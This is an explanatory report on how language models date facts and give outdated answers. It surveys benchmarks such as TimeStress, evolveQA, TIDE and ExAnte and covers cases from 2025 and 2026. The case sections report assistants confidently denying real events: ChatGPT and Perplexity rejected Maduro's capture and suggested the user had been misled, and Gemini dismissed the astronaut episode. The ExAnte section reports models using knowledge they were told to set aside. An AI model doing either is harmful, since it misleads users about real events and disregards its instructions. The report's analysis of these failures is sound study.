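In 2021, the best system Chen and colleagues tested correctly answered about 46% of the hard TimeQA questions and about 60% of the easy ones, compared with 87% and 89% for people. The system could read the relevant Wikipedia article, so it did not have to remember the facts. The researchers also took questions it had answered correctly and moved the date to other points in the same interval, where the answer should stay the same. Only 66% of the answers did. If a system names Miami for 2011 and another team for 2013, when both years fall in the same interval, it has made a real error that a consistency check should flag.

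TimeStress tests newer models' recall without giving them an article, using 2,003 well-known facts from Wikidata that each have a start and an end. The best of its 18 models usually ranked a correct date above an incorrect one, but even the most reliable, Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, got every comparison right for only 6% of the facts. Most of the others did so for 2% or less. The measure is strict because each fact has on average 11 correct and 74 incorrect dates, which makes hundreds of possible pairs, and a single error counts as failing the fact.

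The kinds of error are more worrying than the 6%. Even for facts on which a model got at least 95% of the comparisons right, 28% of the wrong dates it chose were far from the right period. For a four-year presidency, "far" means at least four years from the middle of the term. A person who knows that Obama was president throughout 2011 also knows that he was president in May 2011, but the models were less consistent across years, months and full dates. When one of the five most reliable models handled a fact perfectly at one of these levels of precision, it failed at another in 38% of cases on average.

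*A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* includes a test that is closer to dating a claim. Models must say who held a position in a given year, and then when that person held it. GPT-4 answered the first question correctly 31.4% of the time, and both questions correctly 16.5% of the time. The six models got the second question wrong in 47% to 68% of the cases where they had got the first right. In another of the study's eight tests, models had to date major events listed on Wikipedia's pages for individual years.

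| Model | Right year | Right day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 77.0% | 56.3% |
| Command R+ | 75.5% | 38.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.5% | 32.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8% | 13.0% |

The wording of the date also affected the answers. The models gave 28% to 50% fewer correct answers when a phrase such as "5 years ago" replaced the year, while moving the year to the front of the question raised scores by 1% to 5%. Removing the year led to 40% to 48% fewer correct answers, but some of those marked wrong may have been right, since a question without a year can have several correct answers.

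The study also uses rewordings to check consistency, and one of its examples contains both a real contradiction and a possibly spurious one. A model said that the footballer Bernardo Corradi played for Fiorentina in 2006. Asked when he played for Fiorentina, it said that he never did. One of these answers must be wrong. When the question left out the year, the model named the Italian national team, but he could have played for both that team and a club. The study counts both later answers as inconsistent with the first. Consistency across four rewordings predicted whether Llama 3.1's answers were correct 14.9% better than a majority guess on a balanced test set, which is not enough to rely on.

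EvolveBench tested 15 models on facts about countries, companies, organisations and athletes up to the end of 2024. GPT-4o came first with an average of 79.36%, but that figure includes easier tasks, such as refusing to answer about a date before a country existed. When the question gave one date and asked what was true then, GPT-4o scored 72%. Accuracy varied widely by subject, averaging about 80% across models for heads of state, 56% for companies, 43% for athletes and 26% for organisations.

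### When the text comes from another date

Giving a model a document does not solve the problem if the document is about another time. In EvolveBench, Zhu and colleagues asked models about a past date but supplied a paragraph about the latest situation. For example, they asked who was US president in July 2007 and supplied a paragraph about Trump's election in 2024. Across five models, scores fell by an average of 47.66% compared with giving no paragraph. When the question was about the present and the paragraph was out of date, scores fell by an average of 18.17%.

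Dates in the text helped both models avoid answering from the later paragraph, which was the wrong one. GPT-4o used that paragraph 14.6% of the time when it included its date and 39.6% of the time when it didn't. For Qwen2.5-72B, the rates were 64.2% and 88.2%, so it usually used the wrong paragraph even when the date was included.

Laws add a further difficulty, because one document can change another. In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, TIDE, from 644 customs documents that the government of Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025. In one timeline, rules from June 2011 set a baggage allowance of 65 kg, and rules from June 2025 reduced it to 36 kg. Both documents are official, and each figure is correct for its own period. To answer correctly, a model has to find the version in force on the relevant date.

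Models generated TIDE's 3,050 questions, and customs experts checked them. The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in three ways: from memory, with a search of the documents, and with the relevant documents supplied. The table shows the best score among the nine.

| Task | Memory | Search | Documents supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find a value in one named document | 41.8% | 94.1% | 88.0% |
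| Find the value in force on a date | 46.4% | 66.7% | 75.3% |
| Work out a date ("three years later"), then find the change | 12.4% | 48.0% | 68.0% |
| Ignore a wrong version in the prompt | 7.9% | 25.1% | 27.6% |
| Average of all eight tasks | 35.4% | 58.1% | 68.5% |

With search, the best score was 27 points lower when the model had to choose between versions than when it only had to read one. The lowest scores came from questions that began with a confident statement of the wrong version. No model answered more than 28% of these correctly, even with the correct text in the same prompt. The text mixes Bangla and English and uses two calendars, so some of the difficulty is probably unrelated to choosing a version. Customs law in one country is also a narrow sample, but tax law and medical guidelines have similar chains of amendments.

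For questions with a single reference date, TIDE gives no marks for an answer with the wrong date, even if the rest is right. How exact the date must be depends on the offset in the question. An offset of up to three months requires the full date, a longer offset stated in months requires the month and year, and an offset stated in years requires only the year. A checker could use a similar rule, requiring more precision when the two claims are close together in time.

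### Using a model to date a claim

The interval test requires a date for each claim. If a model finds the right year 77% of the time, as GPT-4 did for major events, and its errors are independent, it will date both claims correctly about 59% of the time (0.77²). For exact days, the figure is about 32%. Newer models may do better, but claims about minor officials or small organisations are likely to be harder to date than major events.

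Many of these errors would be harmless. If a model dates "James plays for Cleveland" to 2006 when the sentence is from 2007, the sentence still doesn't conflict with a claim that he played for Miami in 2012. But if the model moves a sentence from early 2010 to 2011, it creates a false contradiction with a claim that he played for Miami in 2011. A checker could therefore accept a rough date when the claims are years apart, and look for a source when either date is near a change of team. Claims that are years apart still need some care, because the distant errors in TimeStress show that a model can be wrong by much more than a year.

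It is better to have a model find a date in a document than recall it from memory. The model should return the passage containing the date so that a person or program can check that it is the date of the fact in question, not the date the page was published or the date of an earlier version of a rule. If the passage gives only a year, the checker should record only a year. Adding a month from the model's memory would make the interval look more exact than the evidence allows, and could produce a comparison result that the document doesn't support.

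## evolveQA and related experiments: models with different knowledge cutoffs

evolveQA is a set of questions about facts that changed, with a separate answer key for each knowledge cutoff. If a model's training data end in December 2023, its key ends then too, and nobody marks the model wrong for missing later news. This is fair to older models, but it means that two models can give different answers to the same question and both get full marks.

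### How evolveQA finds facts that changed

*When Facts Change* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2025) built evolveQA from three collections of dated announcements: product news from Amazon's cloud business AWS, updates to Microsoft's rival service Azure, and World Health Organization reports on disease outbreaks. Earlier datasets such as TimeQA drew on Wikidata, and models tend to remember its well-known subjects unusually well.

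Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, listed the main subjects of each document and briefly described what the text discussed. The researchers grouped documents with the same subject and similar descriptions, then split them into three-sentence passages and grouped those. Each final group dealt with one detail, such as the storage capacity of a particular device. Sonnet then wrote a question about that detail and took an answer from each document that had enough evidence for one.

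To set the answer key for each model, the researchers removed every document published after the model's cutoff and dropped questions whose answer had not changed by that date. This left 717 questions for a cutoff of August 2023 and 922 for August 2024. Four authors checked a sample of 100 questions and found about 92% of the reference answers correct. Only 80% of the questions passed all three quality checks, so a difference of a few points between two models doesn't mean much.

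### One question with two correct answers

One evolveQA question asks how many AWS regions support Amazon Kendra, a search service for companies. (A region is an area where AWS runs data centres.) The answer was 4, then 5, then 7. Suppose the number rose to 5 in March 2023 and to 7 in February 2024, and someone asks two models the question in June 2024. (These dates are invented.)

| | Model A | Model B |
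| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge cutoff | December 2023 | May 2024 |
| Answer in the model's key | 5 | 7 |
| Model's answer | 5 | 7 |
| Score | Correct | Correct |
| True at the model's cutoff | Yes | Yes |
| True in June 2024 | No | Yes |

"5 in December 2023" and "7 in May 2024" can both be true, but "5" is out of date as an answer in June 2024. The score shows whether a model gave the latest value it could have learned, which may not be the value a user needs.

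If Model B had also answered "5", the two models would have agreed, but the answer would count as correct for Model A and outdated for Model B, because Model B's training data extends past the change.

Some evolveQA questions have several correct answers at once. One is about how Kendra obtains information on which users may see which documents. AWS has added new methods without withdrawing the old ones, so an answer that names an older method is still correct, but a strict judge might call it outdated. The shares of outdated answers below may therefore be somewhat too high.

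### Results for 12 models

Nakshatri and colleagues tested 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, without letting them search. They asked about each fact in three formats. The first was an open-ended question with no hints. The second was a multiple-choice question that listed the current answer alongside wrong ones, including older answers where possible. The third was a pair of yes-or-no questions, one with the current value and one with a false value, and a model had to get both right. The pairing matters because some models say yes too easily. On similar questions about unchanging facts, Google's small Gemma 3 4B agreed with about 63% of the false statements.

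For comparison, the researchers used the same three sources to write questions about facts that had not changed. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the open-ended answers as current, outdated or otherwise incorrect, and about 96% of its verdicts were correct in a human check. The table gives results for four of the models on the AWS questions.

| Model | Unchanged facts, open-ended | Changed facts, open-ended | Outdated answers, open-ended | Changed facts, multiple choice |
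| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 55.4% | 29.6% | 42.9% | 60.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 46.4% | 27.0% | 50.2% | 63.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.1% | 18.5% | 47.6% | 65.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.8% | 12.2% | 36.7% | 52.9% |

The largest drop was 31 percentage points, for Claude 3 Haiku on the disease reports, where it scored 60.7% on unchanged facts and 29.4% on changed ones. Scores were lower for changed facts in 35 of the 36 comparisons across 12 models and three sources. Some of the gap may come from the topics, because the researchers left the four topics with the most changes out of the comparison set.

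Depending on the model and the source, between 23% and 55% of the open-ended answers were already outdated at the model's own knowledge cutoff, so differences in cutoffs can't explain these errors.

When a model had given an outdated answer, it often picked the current one from the multiple-choice list, in 45% of cases for AWS, 41% for Azure and 32% for the disease reports. Nakshatri and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the newer value but often fail to give it. Guessing must account for some of the correct choices, since picking at random from four options would be right 25% of the time, not far below the 32%.

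### Why a stated cutoff does not date an answer

Most of a model's training data are older than its cutoff. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) investigated which date a model's knowledge of a given source reflects. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well each model predicted the words of each version. They call the month with the best predictions the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, as opposed to the reported cutoff that its developers announce.

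For Pythia, an open model whose training data included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, the best month was March 2020. For RedPajama, whose training data included a March 2023 copy, it was in mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data came from versions older than 2023.

Much of that older text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its releases contain many old pages, and one from 2023 can include Wikipedia text from as far back as 2016. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their programs miss copies that differ slightly, for example in the citation numbers. The developers of another model, FalconRW, had excluded Wikipedia's own site. The model still best matched the version of Wikipedia from around January 2020, because other websites had copied the articles.

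Pythia probably did better because its developers deliberately included the March 2020 copy three times. A version of Pythia trained without the extra copies matched an earlier date. The effective cutoff therefore depends on how often each version appears in the data, and it can differ between sources within the same model. Cheng and colleagues give the example of someone asking for tax advice from a model that has a 2023 cutoff but reflects the 2022 tax code.

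In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) tested models' answers to questions rather than how well the models predicted the words of old articles. They used Wikipedia tables to make 20,148 questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023, and compared the models' answers with the correct ones for each year. Meta's Llama 2 has a cutoff of September 2022, but its answers best matched the correct ones for 2019.

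The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how many words an answer shares with the reference. The largest Llama 2 model scored 17.2 against the answers for 2022. When the researchers counted the best match from any year, it scored 55.9. The second score is generous because the average test question had about 17 different answers to match. Even so, many of the model's answers were evidently right for some other year. The lag is probably because people keep writing about a year long after it ends, so training data that stops in 2022 contains much less about 2022 than about 2019.

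Both studies tested models released by early 2024, and developers may since have changed how they choose and repeat their training data. The later evolveQA results suggest that the problem persisted in models with cutoffs up to August 2024. The newest of these, GPT-5-mini, gave outdated answers to 31–45% of the open-ended questions.

Nakshatri and colleagues also tried to confirm that Llama 3.1 8B had no information from after its cutoff, but their evidence is weak. They used a statistical test to estimate whether documents were in the model's training data. The test flagged 77% to 82% of documents from before the cutoff, but also 50% to 71% of those from after it, which should not have been in the training data. The difference shows that the cutoff has some effect, but the test flagged too many later documents to establish when the model's knowledge ends.

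### Old and new values in the same model

A model trained on text from many years may hold several values for the same fact. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) study such cases in *DYNAMICQA* and call them "intra-memory conflict".

The date in a prompt can affect which answer a model prefers. *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (Herel, Mikolov and colleagues, 2024) put different dates in front of "Donald Trump is the US president" and "Joe Biden is the US president", and compared the probabilities a small Llama model gave the two sentences. The more probable name changed roughly in line with the two men's terms. The models tested on thousands of ordinary news events from 2018 to 2024 did much worse. The best, Gemma 2 27B, chose the right year 55% of the time and the exact day 2% of the time. The version of Gemma trained to follow instructions, which is closer to what people use in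 a chat, chose the right year 44% of the time.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether a new document in the prompt can easily replace an old value. Marjanović and colleagues found that models were less likely to accept the document's answer for changeable facts. Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *MuLan*. They had expected this because they thought models store changeable facts differently.

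*Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) replicated both studies' results, then applied each study's method to the other's data. DynamicQA's method is to give the model a passage with an altered answer and count how often the model adopts that answer. MULAN's method is to take facts the model answers correctly and confidently, add a sentence such as "Imagine that the screenwriter for X is Y", and count how often the model then answers Y. The table shows how often Llama 2 Chat accepted the new answer.

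| Dataset | Method | Unchanging facts | Changeable facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DynamicQA | DynamicQA's | 72.5% | 57.7% |
| DynamicQA | MULAN's | 44.3% | 26.6% |
| MULAN | DynamicQA's | 70.4% | 79.5% |
| MULAN | MULAN's | 38.7% | 52.4% |

For this model, the direction of the difference depends on the dataset, not the method, probably because the datasets define a changeable fact differently. MULAN uses relations whose values change, such as who holds an office. DynamicQA counts how often people edited the fact in Wikipedia, and 1,369 of its 2,495 changeable facts have an edit count of two, only one more than the unchanging ones. An edit may only correct a mistake, and some of the questions ask who directed a film, which does not normally change after release.

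MULAN's result is therefore better evidence about facts that change, but it may not hold for every model. Dey and colleagues applied MULAN's method to three sizes of Gemma 3. The middle-sized model accepted new values more often for changeable facts (47.4%) than for unchangeable ones (37.7%), but for the smallest and largest models the two rates differed by less than one percentage point. Dey and colleagues regard the question as open.

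Research into how models work internally may eventually explain these differences. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, 2026) found that conflicts between stored values often arise and get resolved in a model's final layers, the last stages before its output. Altering those layers had much less effect on real conflicts than on artificial ones. Pham found no single mechanism for handling conflicts and suggests that separate parts of a model may store the competing values. If so, a model could learn a new value without erasing the old one.

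### Asking for an answer "as of" a date

A possible remedy for different cutoffs is to ask both models about the same date. Zhao and colleagues tried this by adding "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question, along with five example questions answered for 2022. Llama 2's score against the 2022 answers rose from 17.2 to 27.4. Further training on 2022 answers, with no date in the question, produced a similar score of 27.9. The best match from any year hardly changed with the prompt (55.9 before and 54.1 after), which suggests that the prompt helped direct the model to a particular year's answers without adding to its knowledge.

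Nakshatri and colleagues found that giving models only a "current date" made little difference. GPT-5-mini's score rose by 0.2 points on the AWS questions and fell by 4.5 points on the disease reports. The test may understate the effect of a date, because they picked a random date before the model's cutoff. If that date came before the last change, a model that followed it would have given an older value and been marked wrong. Specifying which product and detail the question was about helped more, raising scores by up to 11 points, so some of the errors probably came from unclear questions.

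To answer as an older model would, a newer model also has to set aside what it learned later. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ExAnte* with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one task, they told a model to assume an earlier date and then asked for the exact date of a disaster, election result or other event that happened after that date. The right response was to decline. They first checked that the model knew when the event happened. The table shows how often the models gave the event's date anyway, both when told only to assume the earlier date and when also told not to use later information.

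| Model and prompt | 1 week before | 1 month before | 1 year before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, date only | 67.3% | 34.0% | 12.1% |
| GPT-4o, with instruction | 38.0% | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date only | 60.3% | 34.8% | 27.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with instruction | 26.7% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, date only | 97.4% | 96.6% | 86.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with instruction | 97.7% | 94.4% | 71.7% |

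The instruction helped GPT-4o and Claude a good deal, though least when the assumed date was close to the event. Asking the models to check their own answers lowered the rates to between 3% and 34%. The paper's sample question for this task contains a mistake. It sets the date at 28 January 2012 and asks when the cruise ship Costa Concordia ran aground, which had happened on 13 January, so answering it would not be an error. If other questions had the same mistake, the rates would be too high.

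A model can also avoid using later knowledge by giving a useless answer. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to forecast share prices a year after the assumed date, 87% of its forecasts were within 3% of the real price, which suggests memorization. The instruction cut that figure to 7%, but the average gap between the model's forecasts and human analysts' grew from $72 to $491.

These tasks are harder in one way than asking who ran a company in 2022, which has a known answer and only requires a model to pick the right period. Another ExAnte task is more like the company question. It asks for facts about a topic using only information from before a given date. The models included later information in 10% to 23% of cases, and none of the prompts made much difference. The figure may be too high, because Liu and colleagues counted a fact as later if it was in the new Wikipedia page but not the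 old one, and editors often add old facts to a page years afterwards.

The three models are from 2024, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. Still, an "as of" phrase in the prompt does not guarantee that the answer reflects that date.

### What a checker can infer from a cutoff

Models A and B, with cutoffs in December 2023 and May 2024, might give different answers about a single-valued relation. When a model does not search, its cutoff only sets the latest date its evidence can come from, so a checker also needs a dated source showing when the value last changed.

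| Last change | What the cutoffs can explain |
| --- | --- |
| Before December 2023 | Both models could have learned the current value, so the cutoffs do not explain the difference. |
| Between the two cutoffs | Only Model B could have learned the current value. If A gives the old value and B the new one, the cutoffs can explain the difference. |
| After May 2024 | Neither model could have learned the current value after it took effect. Both answers are probably wrong for today. |

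If a value changed between two models' cutoffs, the model with the later cutoff may still give the old value, as models in evolveQA often did, so its answer should be checked before it is preferred. Two models with the same cutoff can also disagree, because the old and new values may appear a different number of times in their training data.

If a model gives an answer that became true only after its cutoff, a checker should find out why. The system may have searched the web, the stated cutoff may be wrong, or the model may have guessed. The change may also have been publicly known before the cutoff, as with a law that passes one year and takes effect the next.

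A model's statement about the date of its knowledge also needs checking, because it can be wrong. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 2 to begin its answers with "Based on my latest knowledge for this question from year", followed by a year, which gives a checker a date to look up.

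## The pope and the capture of Maduro: out-of-date answers in 2025 and 2026

The cutoff experiments tested models that could not search the web. Most assistants people use today can, but journalists and fact-checkers who tested such assistants in 2025 and 2026 still received outdated answers, even though search should make such answers rare. In one case, the same reply also contained the newer fact.

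### How European broadcasters tested four assistants

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one of these tests with the BBC. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters from 18 countries took part, in 14 languages. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity 30 questions based on real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" The broadcasters started a new chat for every question and asked the assistant to use their own reporting where possible. Those that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test.

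A total of 271 journalists judged 2,709 answers to these questions, and 353 more to questions that some broadcasters had added. They did not know which assistant had produced each answer. They classed an issue as "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader. Each answer carried the date it was produced, and the journalists had instructions to judge it by the facts on that date, even if the story had since changed.

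| Type of significant issue | Share of answers |
| --- | --- |
| Any | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |

The accuracy figure, which includes misquotations, was between 18% and 22% for all four assistants. The counts for factual accuracy alone add up to 464 answers, or 17%.

Neither figure shows how often answers were out of date, because the EBU and the BBC call outdated information one of the most common problems but do not count it separately. The study's design could also have affected how many answers were outdated. The organisers had to fix the questions well in advance, so fewer of the stories were still changing when the assistants answered, which could have lowered the number. But asking for one broadcaster's reporting could have raised it, since an assistant may have used an old article when a newer one was available elsewhere.

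The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Among the BBC's answers alone, the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% of 362 to 25% of 237, a difference small enough to be chance. The EBU does not seem to have repeated the study since. In July 2026 it was still citing the October 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

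### Three answers that named a dead pope

Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, and the cardinals elected Leo XIV on 8 May. About three weeks later, three of the four assistants named Francis as the current pope.

| Assistant | Broadcaster and date | Answer | Sources given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Yle (Finland, in Swedish), 28 May | Francis | A Yle page and Wikipedia's article about Yle |
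| Gemini | NOS (Netherlands), 29 May | Francis | None |
| Copilot | NOS (Netherlands), 30 May | Francis, who "died on April 21, 2025" | Dutch Wikipedia's article about Francis |

These answers came a little over five weeks after Francis died. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* says ChatGPT made its error "several months" after his death, which makes the assistant look much further out of date than it was.

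The EBU and the BBC do not report how many of the roughly 90 answers to this question named Francis. They list the six questions that most often led to significant problems other than sourcing, and the six that least often did. The pope question is on neither list, so between 18% and 38% of its answers, or about 17 to 35, must have had such problems. Some of those problems may not have involved the name.

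The three errors probably had different causes, and a knowledge cutoff probably explains only Gemini's. Copilot's answer included the date of death, so it drew on information from 21 April or later. ChatGPT's cited source contained the correct name, according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide to the errors. Only Gemini's answer, which cited nothing, looks as if it came from the model's training data alone.

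In other cases an assistant found an old page and read it correctly. Copilot told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not joined. It cited a 2023 CBC article that was accurate when published, but Sweden joined in 2024, bringing the total to 32. Copilot also told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", based on a 2006 article.

ChatEurope (2026), a European media project, describes a similar difficulty with its chatbot, which answers questions about the EU only from its partners' news articles. The chatbot does best when a question names a topic, a place and a period. With vaguer questions, such as "What does NATO do?", it is more likely to draw on articles from a different period than the user meant.

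### The same questions every day for ten weeks

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a newer study by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, tested how answers change from day to day. Researchers put the same 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The answers were usually correct, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study. But on 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Some answers from Gemini and Claude gave asylum seekers' weekly allowance as £8.86, the rate before it rose to £9.95 in June 2025.

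Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The women's team won the European Championship in both years, so "2022" was out of date. The correct answer did not change during the ten weeks, so each of these models did contradict itself.

One of Gemini's errors came from counting an extra day. On 4 August it said 12,210 migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. Full Fact found that Gemini had taken the total up to 1 August (14,526) and correctly subtracted the arrivals in July (2,316), but the result still included the people who arrived on 1 August.

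### ChatGPT, Perplexity and the news from Caracas

On the morning of 3 January 2026, President Trump announced that US forces had captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. A little before 9 a.m. on the US East Coast, the technology magazine WIRED asked Perplexity and the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes much of WIRED's article.

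ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," and attributed the user's belief to causes such as sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity also rejected the premise, adding that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025". Claude and Gemini did not make this mistake, according to the AI critic Gary Marcus, whom WIRED had asked for comment. *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* gives Marcus's own account of the exchange.

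The version of ChatGPT that WIRED used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. A Slashdot reader gave Claude's cutoff as January 2025. The raid was only hours old, so no model could have learned about it in training, whatever its cutoff. To report it reliably, a system needed current information, such as web search results.

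Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, explained the failure to WIRED by saying that the question had triggered a "likely fraud" flag. The Tow Center takes this to mean that the system devoted less computing power to the question and so may have answered from old data.

Some suspicion was reasonable that day. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* identifies fakes among the pictures that spread after the announcement. However, the capture itself was real, and Marcus notes that accurate reports were already available when WIRED asked its question.

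### Expected behaviour or a defect

WIRED called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because a model's knowledge ends at its cutoff. Marcus told the magazine that pure language models are "inevitably stuck in the past".

The Tow Center disagrees that the training cutoff was the real limit, arguing that the answers would then have been consistently out of date. Its researchers put WIRED's question to ChatGPT on 5 January, two days after the raid, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the model probably had the same training data when it gave the wrong answer and the right one.

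The Tow Center attributes the out-of-date answers to ChatGPT's inconsistency about when it searches. Searches cost money and slow down the reply, so most assistants use an automatic system to decide whether to search, based on the question's wording and context. That system may wrongly classify the training data as sufficient. AI companies do not disclose how these systems work.

Repeating a query once cannot establish this explanation. The search tool might have found little early on 3 January and plenty on the 5th. OpenAI might also have fixed the problem, as Marcus suspected when he tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after WIRED and could not reproduce the error. Slashdot readers reported correct answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot that afternoon. These reports are informal, but they suggest that the change took hours rather than days. To find the cause, someone would have to ask the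 question many times within the same hour and record each time whether the system searched. Under all three explanations, something other than the cutoff changed the answer.

WIRED and the Tow Center also seem to use "expected" differently. WIRED means that nobody who knows how these models work should be surprised. The Tow Center means what customers are entitled to expect when OpenAI tells them that ChatGPT "will choose to search the Web based on what you ask", and it calls a failure to search on a plain question about current events "a product defect". Both points can be right, but the Tow Center's is more useful for judging a product that comes with search, because users can't see how the system has classified their question.

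### Whether a stale answer is a genuine contradiction

Suppose two assistants are asked on 28 May 2025 who the pope is, and one answers "Francis" while the other answers "Leo XIV". On one view the answers are compatible, because Francis was pope at the date of the first assistant's evidence and Leo was pope at the date of the second's. The scoring in evolveQA is close to this view, since it can give full marks to both an old value and a new one. On this view, an answer from a model's parameters, which date from an earlier time, is like a letter written in March that says "I am in Rome". The sentence is not false just because the writer has gone home by the time the letter is opened in June.

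On the other view, a present-tense answer is a claim about the time when the question is asked. Francis was not pope on 28 May, and since there is only one pope at a time, the two answers contradict each other. The EBU and the BBC take this view. Their toolkit classes an answer as inaccurate if it contains statements that "may have been true in the past but no longer are" and this makes the answer wrong.

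The second view is a more convincing account of what the answer claims. The person in Rome was writing in March about March, and the reader can usually see the date on the letter. The assistant was replying on 28 May to a user who wanted to know who was pope that day. Nothing in its answer pointed to an earlier time, such as when its training data ended.

The first view also implies that no outdated answer could contradict the news, which few people would accept. "US forces have not captured Maduro" was true on 2 January. If every answer implicitly applied only to its evidence date, that sentence would be compatible with "US forces captured Maduro this morning".

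Copilot's answer about the pope is also wrong under the first view. Copilot had information about Francis's death, so "Francis is pope" was false even at its evidence date. There was no pope between 21 April and 8 May, so a system whose information ended in that period should have named nobody.

Adding "as far as I know" makes a claim less confident but doesn't change the date the claim is about. A friend who says in late May that "as far as I know, Francis is pope" may have good reasons for thinking so, but is still wrong. The same is true of an AI's answer even if, as a defender of the first view might reply, users know about cutoffs and therefore understand every answer as beginning with that phrase.

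The first view still helps find the cause of an error, because a developer needs to know whether a system lacked the news or had it and failed to use it. It also gives the right result when the questions were asked at different times, as with the answers "Francis" on 1 April and "Leo XIV" on 28 May.

### What "as of my last update" changes

An assistant can avoid a false claim by giving the date of its information. The answers below are invented. Assume that a system last updated in January 2025 gives each of them on 28 May 2025.

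| Answer | Time the claim is about | True? | Conflicts with "Leo XIV is pope"? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The pope is Francis." | 28 May | No | Yes |
| "As far as I know, the pope is Francis." | 28 May | No, but cautious | Yes |
| "As of my last update, the pope was Francis." | The last update | Yes | No |
| "In January 2025, the pope was Francis." | January | Yes | No |

The third answer is true, but neither the user nor a checker can tell from it whether the last update was one week ago or two years ago. The fourth answer is better because anyone can check it.

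The user can't learn from either answer who is pope on 28 May. A system could begin every reply with "as of my last update" and rarely be wrong about current affairs, yet be of little use to anyone who wanted the news. A checker should therefore record such an answer as true but incomplete, and a system that can search should look up the current answer.

A date also applies only to the claim it is attached to. The Tow Center calls Perplexity's response "technically accurate" because it included "as of late 2025". That is a fair description of the clause about Maduro being president, but not of the whole response, which also stated, without a date, that there "has been no invasion" that led to his capture. This was false when WIRED asked, and information from late 2025 could not have shown what happened on 3 January.

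### Why a denial is harder to excuse than an old name

"The pope is Francis" and "Maduro has not been captured" both rely on the assumption that nothing relevant has happened between the date of the system's evidence and the time of the question. This assumption is usually safe for popes, since the office became vacant only 11 times between 1900 and 2025, or about once every 11 years. A name that was right a year ago will therefore still be right about nine times out of ten. The question "Who is the Pope?" also contains no hint that something has changed.

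WIRED's question did give such a hint, because it named a specific event. ChatGPT's training data had ended about 15 months earlier and could not show whether the event had happened. Many surprising claims about world leaders are rumours, so an assistant should not accept every premise in a question. Doubt about a premise is a reason to search, or to answer that the training data contain no record of the event, but it is not enough to support the answer "That didn't happen."

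The two errors also affect users differently. Someone who gets an old name may soon see the correct one in the news. People who asked about Maduro's capture had probably already seen the news, and ChatGPT and Perplexity described it as likely misinformation. The Tow Center warns that such answers could persuade people that they have been manipulated.

Gemini gave a similar denial on 10 June 2025, when the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked it why NASA astronauts "were" stuck in space. It called this "a misconception" and suggested that science fiction films might have confused the user. In fact, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams had spent just over nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days, after their spacecraft malfunctioned. They had returned by June, so Gemini was right that no astronauts were "currently stranded". But the question was about the past,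 and a checker that tested only the claim about the present would have missed the error.

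## LocQA and a legal audit: which country a model assumes

An answer for the wrong country can be harder to notice than an outdated one, because it can be current and accurate for another country. Two studies from 2026 measured which country models assume when a question doesn't name one. One covers everyday facts in 12 languages, and the other covers law and public services in English and Chinese.

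### Questions that name no country

Researchers at Google and two universities released the LocQA dataset in April 2026 with the paper *Location Not Found*. The dataset has 44 questions in 12 languages, such as "What is the national emergency phone number?" and "When does the fiscal year start?" None of the questions names a place, so the language is the only clue to where the user lives.

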